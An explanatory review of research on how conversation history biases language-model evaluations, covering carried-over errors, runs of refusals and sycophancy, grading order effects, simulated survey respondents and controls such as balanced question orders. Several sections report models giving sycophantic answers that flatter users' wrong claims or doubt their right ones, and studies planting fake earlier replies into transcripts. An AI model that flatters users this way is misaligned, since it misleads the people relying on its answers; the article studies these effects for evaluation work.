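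To rule out length as the cause, the researchers took 96 of the polluted responses, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 respond again. None of the new responses showed pollution, but the definition of pollution nearly guarantees this result. If the earlier reply is now a passage from Wikipedia, the model can't carry over a false fact or a piece of code from the original. Comparing the number of mistakes of any kind under the two histories would have been more informative. The researchers also didn't regenerate the responses with the original history, so it's unclear how many of the 96 would have been free of pollution on a second try anyway.

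In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies", calling them "unrelated garbage text". The model treated the filler as its own writing because of where the filler appeared in the transcript.

### Errors traced back to earlier replies

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* examines conversations that ended in a wrong answer to find the cause. The researchers split maths problems into pieces and gave the model one piece per turn. In one problem, a man attends two-hour physical therapy sessions twice a week for six weeks. Before the user gave the price, the model made up a condition that insurance would cover 80% of the cost. When the user then gave a price of $125 an hour, the model took 80% off the correct total of $6 \times 2 \times 2 \times 125 = 3{,}000$ dollars and answered $600.

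When GPT-4o classified the failures by cause, it attributed 70–90% of them to earlier replies, which either contained an error that the tested model carried forward or were correct but misleading. The rest were new mistakes in the final turn. The share attributed to earlier replies was still above 70% for o3 and GPT-5-mini, which reason before they answer.

These percentages probably overstate how often earlier replies cause failures in general. The researchers kept only problems the model could solve more than 70% of the time when it got all the information at once, which removes many cases where the model would have failed anyway. Also, a model that tries to answer before it has all the facts will nearly always be wrong, so almost any final mistake will follow an earlier one. GPT-4o could detect that the two mistakes were similar, but not whether the final answer would have been right without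 the earlier reply.

Huang and colleagues came closer to that test by giving their four models 103 maths problems in pieces and replacing the models' replies with a placeholder. Accuracy recovered only partly, so the earlier replies caused some of the loss. The rest may have occurred because problems given in pieces are harder in themselves, or because the placeholder confused the models.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* also reports that accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the models got the problems in pieces, while the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts fell by less than 7%. The researchers conclude that the models could still solve the problems but that the history had "hijacked" their most likely answer. The first part seems right. The second doesn't follow, because eight attempts hide almost any occasional failure. If the chance of a right answer falls from 90%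 to 70%, the chance of at least one success in eight is still

$$1 - 0.3^8 \approx 99.99\%$$

whatever caused the fall.

Training can reduce the problem. One method rewards models for final replies that would also have been likely if the user had given all the information at once. On maths problems given in pieces, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 64% to 86%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, raised it to 80%.

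### Whether one false answer leads to another

Unlike the running total and the maths problems, trivia questions don't build on earlier steps, so a false answer to one shouldn't affect the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether false answers still come in runs, and whether refusals of harmful requests and sycophancy do too. In one test of sycophancy, the user confidently gave a wrong answer. In the other, the user gave a right answer but invited correction, and the model counted as sycophantic if it didn't simply confirm the answer.

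Three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each went through 100 conversations per dataset. Simhi and colleagues marked every turn + if the model showed the behaviour and − if it didn't. They then treated the conversation as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} P(+\mid +) & P(-\mid +) \\ P(+\mid -) & P(-\mid -) \end{pmatrix}$$

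The trace is the sum of the diagonal, which contains the chances of staying in the same state. Since $P(-\mid -) = 1 - P(+\mid -)$,

$$\text{Tr}(T) = 1 + P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -)$$

A trace of 1 means the previous turn makes no difference, and a trace of 1.13 means the behaviour is 13 percentage points more likely after a turn that showed it than after one that didn't.

In the main experiment, the researchers put similar questions next to each other. In a second version, they shuffled them. The first three columns of figures come from the main experiment, and all are averages over the three models:

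| Behaviour and dataset | Rate after + | Rate after − | Trace, similar questions | Trace, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 1.12 |
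| Sycophancy, user is wrong but sure | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 1.06 |

Simhi and colleagues interpret the high traces as evidence that a model's past behaviour biases its later behaviour. They also tested two closed models on the false-answer and sycophancy datasets, where the traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

But putting similar questions together can produce a high trace without any carry-over effect. Suppose that half of the requests are about topics where the model refuses 95% of the time and half are about topics where it refuses 25% of the time. Each answer is independent of the history, and neighbouring requests are always from the same half. The refusal rate after a refusal is then

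$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^2 + 0.5 \times 0.25^2}{0.6} \approx 0.80$$

and after a non-refusal it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.4} \approx 0.29$$

The trace is 1.51, close to what the researchers found for refusal, even though no answer affected any other. Requests about making weapons tend to come next to each other, and the model refuses them.

Shuffling removed most of the effect, and almost all of it for false answers. The average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carry-over effects depend on a coherent conversation. That may be true, but shuffling also separates similar questions, so the same drop would occur even without a carry-over effect. The shuffled traces are better evidence of how history affects answers, and they suggest a small effect on sycophancy, perhaps a smaller one on refusal, and none on false answers.

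A more direct check is to ask the same question after different histories. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that had appeared after both a + and a −. Their figures imply a trace of 1.03 for both sets of trivia questions, 1.05 and 1.17 for refusal, and 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy. These results support the same ranking as the shuffled results, with sycophancy ahead of refusal and an effect close to zero for false answers.

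Even this check doesn't fully hold the question constant unless the researchers compared each question only with itself, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. If they pooled the questions, the ones that usually provoke a refusal could still be more common after refusals. The previous question also changed along with the previous answer, so a carry-over effect could come from the question rather than the answer. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions might make a model more likely to refuse the next request, however it responded to the first.

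The researchers also counted how often Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour changed when a question came up again in another conversation. It changed for 9–33% of repeated questions when similar questions were grouped together and for 8–25% when they were shuffled. The model always picked its most likely token, so nearly all of these changes must come from the conversation history. The counts don't show whether the model became more or less like its previous turn.

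The missing control is to ask the similar questions in the same order, each in a fresh conversation, and calculate the trace from those answers. Any trace above 1 would come from the questions alone. The carry-over effect would be the amount by which the trace from the shared conversation exceeds the trace from the fresh ones.

### An angle between two kinds of answer

In the three open-weight models, Simhi and colleagues also averaged the activations at the start of each answer, separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34–67 degrees for refusal, 15–28 for sycophancy and 6–14 for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with higher traces (rank correlation .78). When a model switched from one state to the other, its activations turned only 77% of the full angle on average.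 The researchers describe this as a geometric trap that makes it hard for the model to leave its current state.

In the shuffled conversations, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell close to 1, which counts against that description. A wide angle doesn't trap a model by itself, and more likely reflects how different refusing is from answering. A refusal begins with something like "I'm sorry", whereas a false answer to a trivia question begins much like a true one. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. Armstrong removed a direction from the activations and measured how much of the carry-over effect remained, which is much stronger evidence of a mechanism.

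### Models that grade many items in one conversation

Grading is more like a questionnaire than any of these tasks are. A model that grades essays one after another rates each on a fixed scale, and no rating should depend on the earlier ones.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students in software engineering. The model graded them either in separate conversations or in one continuous conversation, and either in alphabetical order of file name or in reverse. The researchers ran each arrangement three times at temperature 0 and averaged the results.

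History changed the grades significantly in both orders. It also changed who did well. The researchers measured how closely two sets of grades ranked the students with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the sets agree perfectly apart from a constant difference:

| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate conversations and alphabetical order | .37 |
| Separate conversations and reverse order | .51 |
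| Alphabetical order and reverse order | .53 |

On a larger set of 180 reports, repeated runs in separate conversations correlated at .67 or higher. If history made no difference, the figures in the table should have been even higher, because averaging three runs removes some noise. A student's standing therefore depended partly on which reports the model had graded before.

The evidence that history made the grades worse is weaker. Zhou and colleagues checked how many of the reports with low human grades were also in the model's bottom fifth. The share was 41.7% in separate conversations, 33.3% in alphabetical order and 25% in reverse order. These percentages imply that only 12 reports had low human grades, and that the model found five, four and three of them. In the bottom two fifths, separate conversations and reverse order tied at six. The paper claims that history moves grades away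 from expert judgement, but the differences behind that claim amount to one or two students.

In a much larger experiment, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the earlier verdicts directly. Twelve models answered yes or no to questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges. The verdicts in those exchanges were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split. Over 84,088 calls, the earlier exchanges changed the chance of a given verdict by about 5 percentage points on average.

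Temkit describes this as a shift towards the earlier verdicts, but its formula gives such a shift a positive score, and the reported average is negative (−0.054). The signs may have been reversed somewhere in the analysis. Until this is resolved, the size of the average effect is more trustworthy than its direction. The size is also uncertain, because about 7% of responses didn't contain a clear yes or no. If all of those had gone against the effect, it would have nearly disappeared.

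Some of the other patterns don't depend on the sign of the effect. The effect was about twice as large for items where the model's answers already varied between runs as for items where it always gave the same answer. Fifty earlier exchanges had no more effect than five. It also made no difference whether five one-sided verdicts came at the beginning of a long conversation, at the end or spread throughout, which recency bias would not predict. However, the earlier items changed along with the verdicts, so a history full of noes also contained a lot of bad code. Seeing that code might change how a model judges borderline code, regardless of the verdicts it had given.

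Earlier grades can also influence later ones within a single piece of work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes chat-based exams that GPT-5.2 graded by updating its assessment turn by turn. Claude Fable 5 then graded the finished transcripts from scratch and gave the same grade in 35% of 40 cases, though 80% were within one grade. The researchers had GPT-5.2 regrade the transcripts in the same way and found that the difference came from the grading method, not the change of model.

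The battery has a similar problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when a model scores several qualities of an essay in one reply, its general impression of the essay affects all the scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. The paper also found that averaging repeated calls made scores steadier but no more accurate.

### From marked answers to questionnaires

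A halo effect would be harder to spot in a model's answers to a personality questionnaire than in its essay grading. Researchers can check a model's essay scores against human marks to see whether the scores agree with each other too closely, but they have no such marks for the model's own personality. Questionnaire answers that agree too closely would also raise Cronbach's alpha, just as a good scale does.

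Runs of similar answers would be just as hard to interpret. If the extraversion items came one after another, any model with a consistent level of extraversion would have a trace above 1, so an evaluator would again need to compare it with the trace from fresh conversations.

Temkit's results suggest that earlier answers are most likely to change questionnaire answers that already vary between runs, such as a rating that is 3 in half the runs and 4 in the other half. If five earlier answers have as much effect as fifty, most of the change should also appear near the start of the questionnaire. An evaluator who drops the first few answers as a warm-up would then remove the ones that history affected least.

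Reasoning made the Qwen3 models immune to planted errors in the running total, but it may not give similar protection in questionnaires. A reasoning model can look up the values again and check the sum, whatever its earlier replies were. It has nothing comparable to check when it decides whether it "tends to be quiet", and its own earlier ratings may be the most relevant evidence in the transcript. That could be why DeepSeek-R1's personality scores became less steady with conversation history.

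## Simulated survey respondents who see their own earlier answers

Researchers usually simulate survey respondents with a method called silicon sampling. They give a language model a profile that includes traits such as age, sex, education and party, have it answer a survey as that person, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of profiles. When the model answers as a 45-year-old woman with a college degree, for example, researchers can compare its answers with those of real women like her. They can then check whether conversation history makes the answers more realistic as well as more consistent.

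### Why one person's answers go together

People who say they are satisfied with life usually also say they are happy. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses this pair of answers to explain the problem with having a model answer each question separately. Suppose half of a group is satisfied and half is happy. The result for each question is 50% whether all of the satisfied people are happy or none of them are.

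In single-item presentation, a model that knows only the profile draws the two answers independently, so they match half the time whatever real people are like. Some correlation survives in the whole sample, because different profiles get different answers. If $A$ and $B$ are the answers to two questions, their covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(A,B) = E\big[\text{Cov}(A,B \mid \text{profile})\big] + \text{Cov}\big(E[A \mid \text{profile}],\, E[B \mid \text{profile}]\big)$$

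The covariance between answers to two survey questions has two parts. One is the covariance among people with the same profile, and the other comes from differences between profiles, such as Republicans scoring higher than Democrats on both questions. If the model answers each question separately with a fixed prompt, the covariance within a profile is zero. If the prompt includes the model's earlier answers, that covariance can be above zero, but it may still be much larger or smaller than in real people.

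### The same survey in three presentations

Kreutner and colleagues compared the three presentations on a survey in which people rate their feelings towards 16 groups, such as Democrats, Muslims and women, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ten models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, each simulated 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). They ran each presentation three times, which produced nearly 11 million answers in total.

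Two measures compare the simulated ratings with the real ones. Individual error is the average absolute difference between a simulated person's rating and the real person's. Group distance (the Wasserstein distance) is how far the simulated ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution within groups defined by gender, race and ideology. Suppose two real people in a group give ratings of 20 and 80. If the simulation swaps their ratings, the individual error is 60 but the group distance is 0. If it gives both people a rating of 50, both measures are 30.

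Lower is better in both halves of the table:

| Model | Group distance, single-item | Group distance, sequential | Group distance, battery | Individual error, single-item | Individual error, sequential | Individual error, battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 | 17.87 | 18.23 | 17.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.68 | 18.29 | 17.68 | 17.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 | 21.23 | 20.98 | 19.72 |
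| Gemma 3 4B | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 | 19.94 | 20.96 | 21.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 | 35.69 | 30.89 | 30.22 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the group distance was about 4% lower in sequential presentation than in single-item presentation, and 8% lower in the battery. Its individual error hardly changed, and its ratings correlated at .64 with the real ones in all three presentations. Sequential presentation reduced the group distance in nine of the ten models, and the battery did so in eight. Gemma 3 4B did best in single-item presentation. Llama-3.2-1B improved the most. It was barely doing the task in single-item presentation, where its ratings correlated at only .10 with the real ones. Seeing other questions and answers may have helped it give the right kind of reply.

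The group distance seems to have fallen partly because the models used the scale more like people do. With the other questions and answers in context, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings of feelings towards gays and lesbians moved towards the middle of the scale, where many real respondents' ratings were.

Neither measure compares two answers from the same person. Shuffling the real ratings within each group, separately for each question, would give a group distance of zero on all 16 questions, even though each simulated person would have a mix of different people's answers. The improvement is therefore evidence that context helps a model match the distribution of answers to each question, but it doesn't show whether a simulated person's answers are related to each other as a real person's are.

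Sequential presentation was also the slowest. On two H100 processors, Llama-3.3-70B took about 1 hour 35 minutes to simulate the full set of respondents with the battery, 3 hours 22 minutes with single items and 9 hours 29 minutes in sequence. The battery also needed about half as many output tokens, 142 per respondent instead of 288. Kreutner and colleagues recommend using the battery by default when the profile is long, once a check shows that it works for the model and task. The check matters because four of the ten models came closest to the human groups in sequential presentation.

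### Real people whom no simulated respondent resembles

To compare whole respondents rather than single answers, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point. The distance between two people is their average difference per question, with the largest possible difference on each question set to 1. For every real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated respondent. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people the simulation covers worst, and divide it by the same figure for the nearest other real person:

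$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{human}}}$$

A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the real people as well as a second sample of real people would. When Kumagae and Kaneko computed the gap for actual second samples, they got 1.000 and 1.001.

They also measure the reverse, the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person, and divide it by the same human figure. If this off-support ratio is above 1, some simulated respondents have combinations of answers unlike any real person's. If it is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and miss the rest.

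Kumagae and Kaneko had six models answer questions from ANES and the World Values Survey, simulating 100 respondents for each of several hundred profiles. The prompt for each question included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers, picked at random. They compared the models with simple statistical baselines fitted to the human answers. One baseline draws each answer independently, at the rates found in people with that profile. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of answers.

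| Survey | Coverage gap of the six models | Independent answers | Copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1.199–1.275 | 1.158 | 1.041 |
| ANES | 1.277–1.370 | 1.250 | 1.091 |

Every model did worse than a baseline that ignores all links between answers. The baselines have an advantage because they are given the correct answer rates, which the models have to estimate. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution on each question. The gap fell to 1.126–1.150 on the World Values Survey and 1.178–1.232 on ANES, slightly smaller than the gap for independent answers.

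Any remaining advantage over the independent baseline must come from links between answers. This advantage is 7% to 27% of what the copula gains from human correlations on the World Values Survey, and 11% to 45% on ANES. The models' answers were therefore linked in a somewhat human way, but much too weakly or partly between the wrong questions. These percentages could be too low, because the adjustment changes answers partly at random and may have broken some humanlike links.

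A popular check on correlations averages the answers within each group and then compares how those averages correlate across groups. It would have missed the problem because it captures only the between-group part of the covariance. On the World Values Survey, the independent baseline scored .994 on this check, while two halves of the real sample scored .995.

#### All earlier answers instead of three

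Kumagae and Kaneko then put every earlier answer in the prompt. They did this for a smaller set of profiles, so the figures differ slightly from the main results:

| | World Values Survey, up to three answers | World Values Survey, all answers | ANES, up to three answers | ANES, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.270 | 1.231 | 1.390 | 1.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.184 | 1.356 | 1.249 |
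| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.268 | 1.258 | 1.354 | 1.276 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.205 | 1.113 | 1.332 | 1.224 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.268 | 1.193 | 1.338 | 1.276 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.279 | 1.243 | 1.274 | 1.156 |
| Independent answers | 1.161 | 1.161 | 1.266 | 1.266 |
| Copula | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.086 | 1.086 |

The coverage gap fell in all twelve cases. Only Gemma 4 12B on the World Values Survey and Llama-3.3-70B on ANES did clearly better than independent answers, and no model matched the copula.

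The off-support ratio rose in eleven of the twelve cases. For GPT-5.4-nano on the World Values Survey, it went from 0.99 to 1.12. The longer history seems to have made the simulated respondents differ more from one another, as reading its own answers did for the model in the earlier example of the outgoing and reserved respondents. More of them were close to real people whom the simulation had missed, but some moved further from all the real respondents. More spread helps when a model's respondents are too alike, but it also made some of GPT-5.4-nano's respondents unlike any real person in the survey.

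The experiment has no condition without any earlier answers, so it can't show how much the first three answers contributed. The earlier answers appeared in the person's description, for example as "You answered..." statements, rather than as the model's own turns. Since authorship affects some models' answers a good deal, asking the questions one after another in an ordinary conversation might give a different result.

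More capable models didn't solve the problem. When shown up to three earlier answers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had gaps of 1.20–1.26. Their off-support ratios fell as low as 0.69, so their simulated respondents clustered more tightly than those of the smaller models. The strongest current models are well ahead of both and might do better.

### Training a model to answer as one person

A model could also learn from real questionnaires how one person's answers are related. Huang, Li and Shao built FR-LLM, which uses two trained copies of a small model. The first copy learns from single questions how often people with a given background choose each answer. The second learns from complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to predict each answer from the same person's earlier ones.

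To simulate a survey, the second copy writes 16 complete questionnaires for each respondent. FR-LLM then picks among them so that the overall answer rates match the first copy's predictions. Suppose the second copy produces these pairs of answers to two yes/no questions, but the first copy predicts that only 50% of people say yes to each:

| | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Yes to each question |
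|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After | 39.7% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 39.7% | 50% |

FR-LLM produces the second row by multiplying each questionnaire's weight by about 0.77 for every yes it contains, then rescaling the weights to total 100%. It doesn't change any answers within a questionnaire, so the two questions stay linked. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly two yes/no answers go together, is 15 before and after.

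Huang, Li and Shao tested the method on 21 questions about values from the European Social Survey and 12 questions from a survey of teachers. The table shows one of the twelve tests, in which Qwen3.5-9B answered values questions that weren't in its training data. The first column is the error in Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the answers correlate. The other two columns measure how far the model's distributions of single answers and of combinations of answers are from the human ones, with 0 being a perfect match.

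| Method | Error in alpha | Single answers | Combinations of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | .507 | .075 | .124 |
| Trained on separate questions | .363 | .024 | .037 |
| Trained to answer in sequence | .084 | .044 | .047 |
| FR-LLM | .078 | .024 | .021 |
| A second sample of real people | .007 | .007 | Below .001 |

Training on separate questions made individual answers much more accurate but left a large error in alpha. Training on questions in sequence removed most of that error but made individual answers less accurate, as it did in 11 of the 12 tests. FR-LLM had the lowest error in alpha and in combinations of answers in all 12 tests.

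Training differences, rather than reading earlier answers, probably account for much of the accuracy lost on single questions. FR-LLM's second copy also answers in sequence, yet before any reweighting it scored .027 on single answers, close to the .024 from separate questions. Of the two sequential models, one was trained on the questions in a fixed order and updated its weights after each question, while the other was trained on them in random order and updated after whole questionnaires.

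The links between answers that FR-LLM learned also helped predict real people's answers. Huang, Li and Shao trained a simple statistical model to predict one answer from a person's other answers and background, then tested it on real respondents. Its average loss (lower is better) was 1.411 when trained on real questionnaires and 1.421 when trained on FR-LLM's. This is good evidence that a model can produce roughly human links between answers if it learns them from human questionnaires. It doesn't show that a model without that training does so when it can see its earlier answers. The questionnaires were also short and their items closely related, which makes the links easier to learn than in a 100-question survey on topics ranging from religion to taxes.

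In a small pricing exercise, the same method produced the highest simulated profit, but its lead over training in sequence could easily have been due to chance because the test had only 97 people.

### A person's real answers and the model's own

FR-LLM's second copy reads real people's answers during training but reads answers it generated itself when it simulates a survey, and these two kinds of history have different effects.

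Suppose that a profile fits two kinds of people equally well. One kind agrees with each of two statements 90% of the time, and the other agrees 10% of the time. If a model knows a real person's first answer and predicts that the second will be the same, it will be right

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

of the time. If the model has to make up the first answer, its guess about that person's second answer is right only half the time, however carefully it follows what it made up. But its own two answers can still match 82% of the time, exactly as often as real people's do.

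Generated answers come from the profile, the model and chance, so unlike a real person's answers, they can't add information about the person that the profile leaves out. They can make later answers depend on earlier ones, and Kreutner and colleagues' results suggest that they may also help the model make better use of the information it already has. This would explain why the history brought Llama-3.3-70B closer to the human groups without making it better at predicting individuals.

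Studies that mix a person's real answers with the model's own earlier predictions are hard to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, predict a person's missing survey answers from some of that person's real ones. Their method puts related questions in one prompt, starting with those similar to questions the person has already answered, so that the model can use its early predictions when making later ones. They compared this with asking one question per prompt, using four surveys, four models and one to three real answers per question. Grouping the questions raised accuracy in 46 of the 48 comparisons. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the World Values Survey, with one real answer per question, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 54.3%. The method also used 58% fewer input tokens on average and took between a third and a fourteenth of the time.

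But putting several questions in the same prompt also shows the model more real answers. In a batch of eight with one real answer per question, the model sees up to eight real answers before each prediction instead of one. The extra real answers could account for the whole gain, even if the model's own earlier predictions were useless. Putting the questions in random order reduced accuracy, but Li and colleagues shuffled the real answers at the same time, so this result doesn't show that the earlier predictions help. To test that, they would need to give the model the same eight real answers and ask the questions separately.

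*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, gives clearer evidence that real answers help. Simulated people given a real respondent's other survey answers were more diverse on all four scales than those given only a demographic profile. Only the simulated people with survey answers reproduced effects that depended on a combination of three factors.

Simulated respondents vary less than real people, even when the model sees many of each person's real earlier answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, each with a profile and 258 answers from a 2025 survey. The model predicted the answers to 22 questions planned for 2026, and the researchers registered its predictions before anyone had answered the questions. It ranked the questions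 well by their average answer (rank correlation .71) and by the difference between city and county residents (.88). But the average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for people. In the simulation, 85% of residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents, and every simulated resident said they never cycled.

The model answered all the new questions in one prompt, so it could also see its own earlier predictions. Bafna and colleagues didn't simulate the same people without the 258 answers or with each question in a separate prompt. Their results show that a simulation with a rich history can be useful for choosing questions, but they don't show which part of the history made it useful.

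### Links that are too strong

Simulated respondents can also be more consistent than people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses human data to estimate the typical answer for someone with a given background. The models' answers followed these estimates more closely than real people's did, with correlations of .549 for GPT-5-mini and .586 for Gemini, compared with .436 for people. However, the models were still poor at predicting individual people's answers.

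Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, similarly found that simulated respondents exaggerated how much more likely people are to share a false story if they believe it. A statistical model also explained much more of the variation in the simulated answers than in real people's.

Real political opinions are often loosely connected. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Philip Converse's 1964 argument that coherent political beliefs are found mostly among people who follow politics closely. It also cites recent work in which simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions. A model that has just given a conservative answer on taxes and then gives one on immigration may look more coherent than many real voters are.

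This can be consistent with the coverage study, where the links between answers were mostly too weak, because answers can be too weakly linked among people with the same profile while differences between profiles are too large. For example, the covariance of two answers might be 0.3 in real people, with 0.2 from differences among people who share a profile and 0.1 from differences between profiles. With single-item presentation, a model that exaggerates the differences between profiles could get 0 and 0.3, so the total would be correct but both parts would be wrong. If history then added the missing 0.2 within profiles, the total would rise to 0.5, and the simulation would look worse on an ordinary correlation test even though the covariance within profiles was now correct.

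Evaluators therefore have to check whether the answers within each simulated profile relate to each other as they do in the human data. They have to do this with more than one question order, because changing the order alone changed some models' results in the housing survey.

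## How to control for conversation history in an evaluation

Earlier answers can make a simulated respondent more realistic, but a grader should give an essay the same mark whatever it has just read. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the score should describe before choosing how to ask the questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators first define what they are measuring, precisely enough to limit what anyone can claim from the results.

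### Choosing what to measure

A questionnaire score could describe three different things:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable presentation | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How the model answers an item with nothing before it | Single-item | Whether it would answer the same way in the middle of a conversation |
| How the model answers in ordinary use | One item at the end of a realistic conversation | Whether other kinds of conversation would change the answer |
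| How the model answers while sitting this test | Sequential or battery, as in the test itself | Whether the answer holds outside the test |

To study ordinary use, an evaluator can collect conversations about coding, homework or travel, copy each one several times, and add a different questionnaire item to the end of each copy. The model then answers each item with no earlier questionnaire answers in the history.

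The main argument for using single items by default is that every model gets exactly the same input. An odd answer can't affect the next one, and question order doesn't matter. The International Network calls this kind of fairness comparability and lists it alongside external validity, which is how closely the test resembles real use. Single items do well on comparability but often badly on external validity.

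Another weakness of fresh conversations is that answers to isolated items can be noncommittal or, as in O'Malley's health questionnaires, implausible. A partial remedy is to show the whole list of items in every fresh conversation but ask for an answer to only one. This gives the model the context without any earlier answers, but it also makes the test easier to recognise.

Single items are best included in every study as a baseline, even if the main result comes from another presentation. Without them, nobody can tell how much of a score is a carry-over effect. *TurnWise* (2026) uses a similar baseline for ordinary chat, comparing a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the reply from the conversation is judged better less than half the time, the conversation made the model worse. Personality scores can't be ranked as better or worse,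 but the difference between the two presentations still measures the carry-over effect.

In a fresh conversation, factors such as the instructions, wording, answer labels and sampling still affect a model's answers. The model may also recognise a well-known personality test item. A conversation isn't fresh if the chat app carries over notes from earlier chats, so evaluators should save the exact requests they send.

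### Balancing the question order

If the items have to share a conversation, the evaluator can at least stop one order from deciding the result. A balanced Latin square does this with as few orders as possible. Here is one for four extraversion items:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Talkative | Quiet | Reserved | Outgoing |
| Order 2 | Quiet | Outgoing | Talkative | Reserved |
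| Order 3 | Outgoing | Reserved | Quiet | Talkative |
| Order 4 | Reserved | Talkative | Outgoing | Quiet |

Each item appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. Moving the first item to the end each time would balance the positions but not the neighbours. If the first order were talkative, quiet, outgoing, reserved, then "quiet" would come directly after "talkative" in three of the four orders.

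Balancing the order of items spreads carry-over effects evenly across the items but doesn't remove them. Suppose a conversation contains four items, and an answer scores 0.4 points higher when at least one item comes before it. Three of the four answers are then inflated in any order, so the average score is 0.3 points too high. The evaluator can detect this only by also asking each item in a fresh conversation and comparing the scores.

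Averaging over orders can also hide differences between their results, as it did in the housing survey. The evaluator should report the results for each order, or at least how much they vary.

A balanced square for the 44-item Big Five Inventory needs 44 orders. An instrument with an odd number of items generally needs twice as many orders as items. Random shuffles are easier, and Kreutner and colleagues' software can produce them automatically, but with ten shuffles, at least 34 of the 44 items never come first. With either method, every model should get the same set of orders.

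### One fixed history for every model

Two models that answer the same questions in the same order still have different histories, because each model's history includes its own answers. Giving both models the same prepared transcript removes that difference.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) uses fixed dialogues to test whether models keep track of long conversations in Chinese. In one task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A model that suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats, fails. The researchers decided on the correct answers before adding irrelevant turns, then checked that the added turns didn't change those answers.

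Using the same fixed history for every model works well when facts in the conversation determine the right answer. A personality questionnaire given after a fixed history measures only how a model describes itself after those particular replies. Replies that suggest a cheerful extravert may be close to what one model would have said and very different from what another would have said. Repeating the questionnaire with several contrasting histories would show how much the choice of history affects the answers.

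Models can sometimes tell that they didn't write a planted reply. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings and planted text that argued for the other option. They then asked the model whether the earlier conversation contained any text it hadn't written. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the planted text in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it was placed, and never flagged unaltered text.

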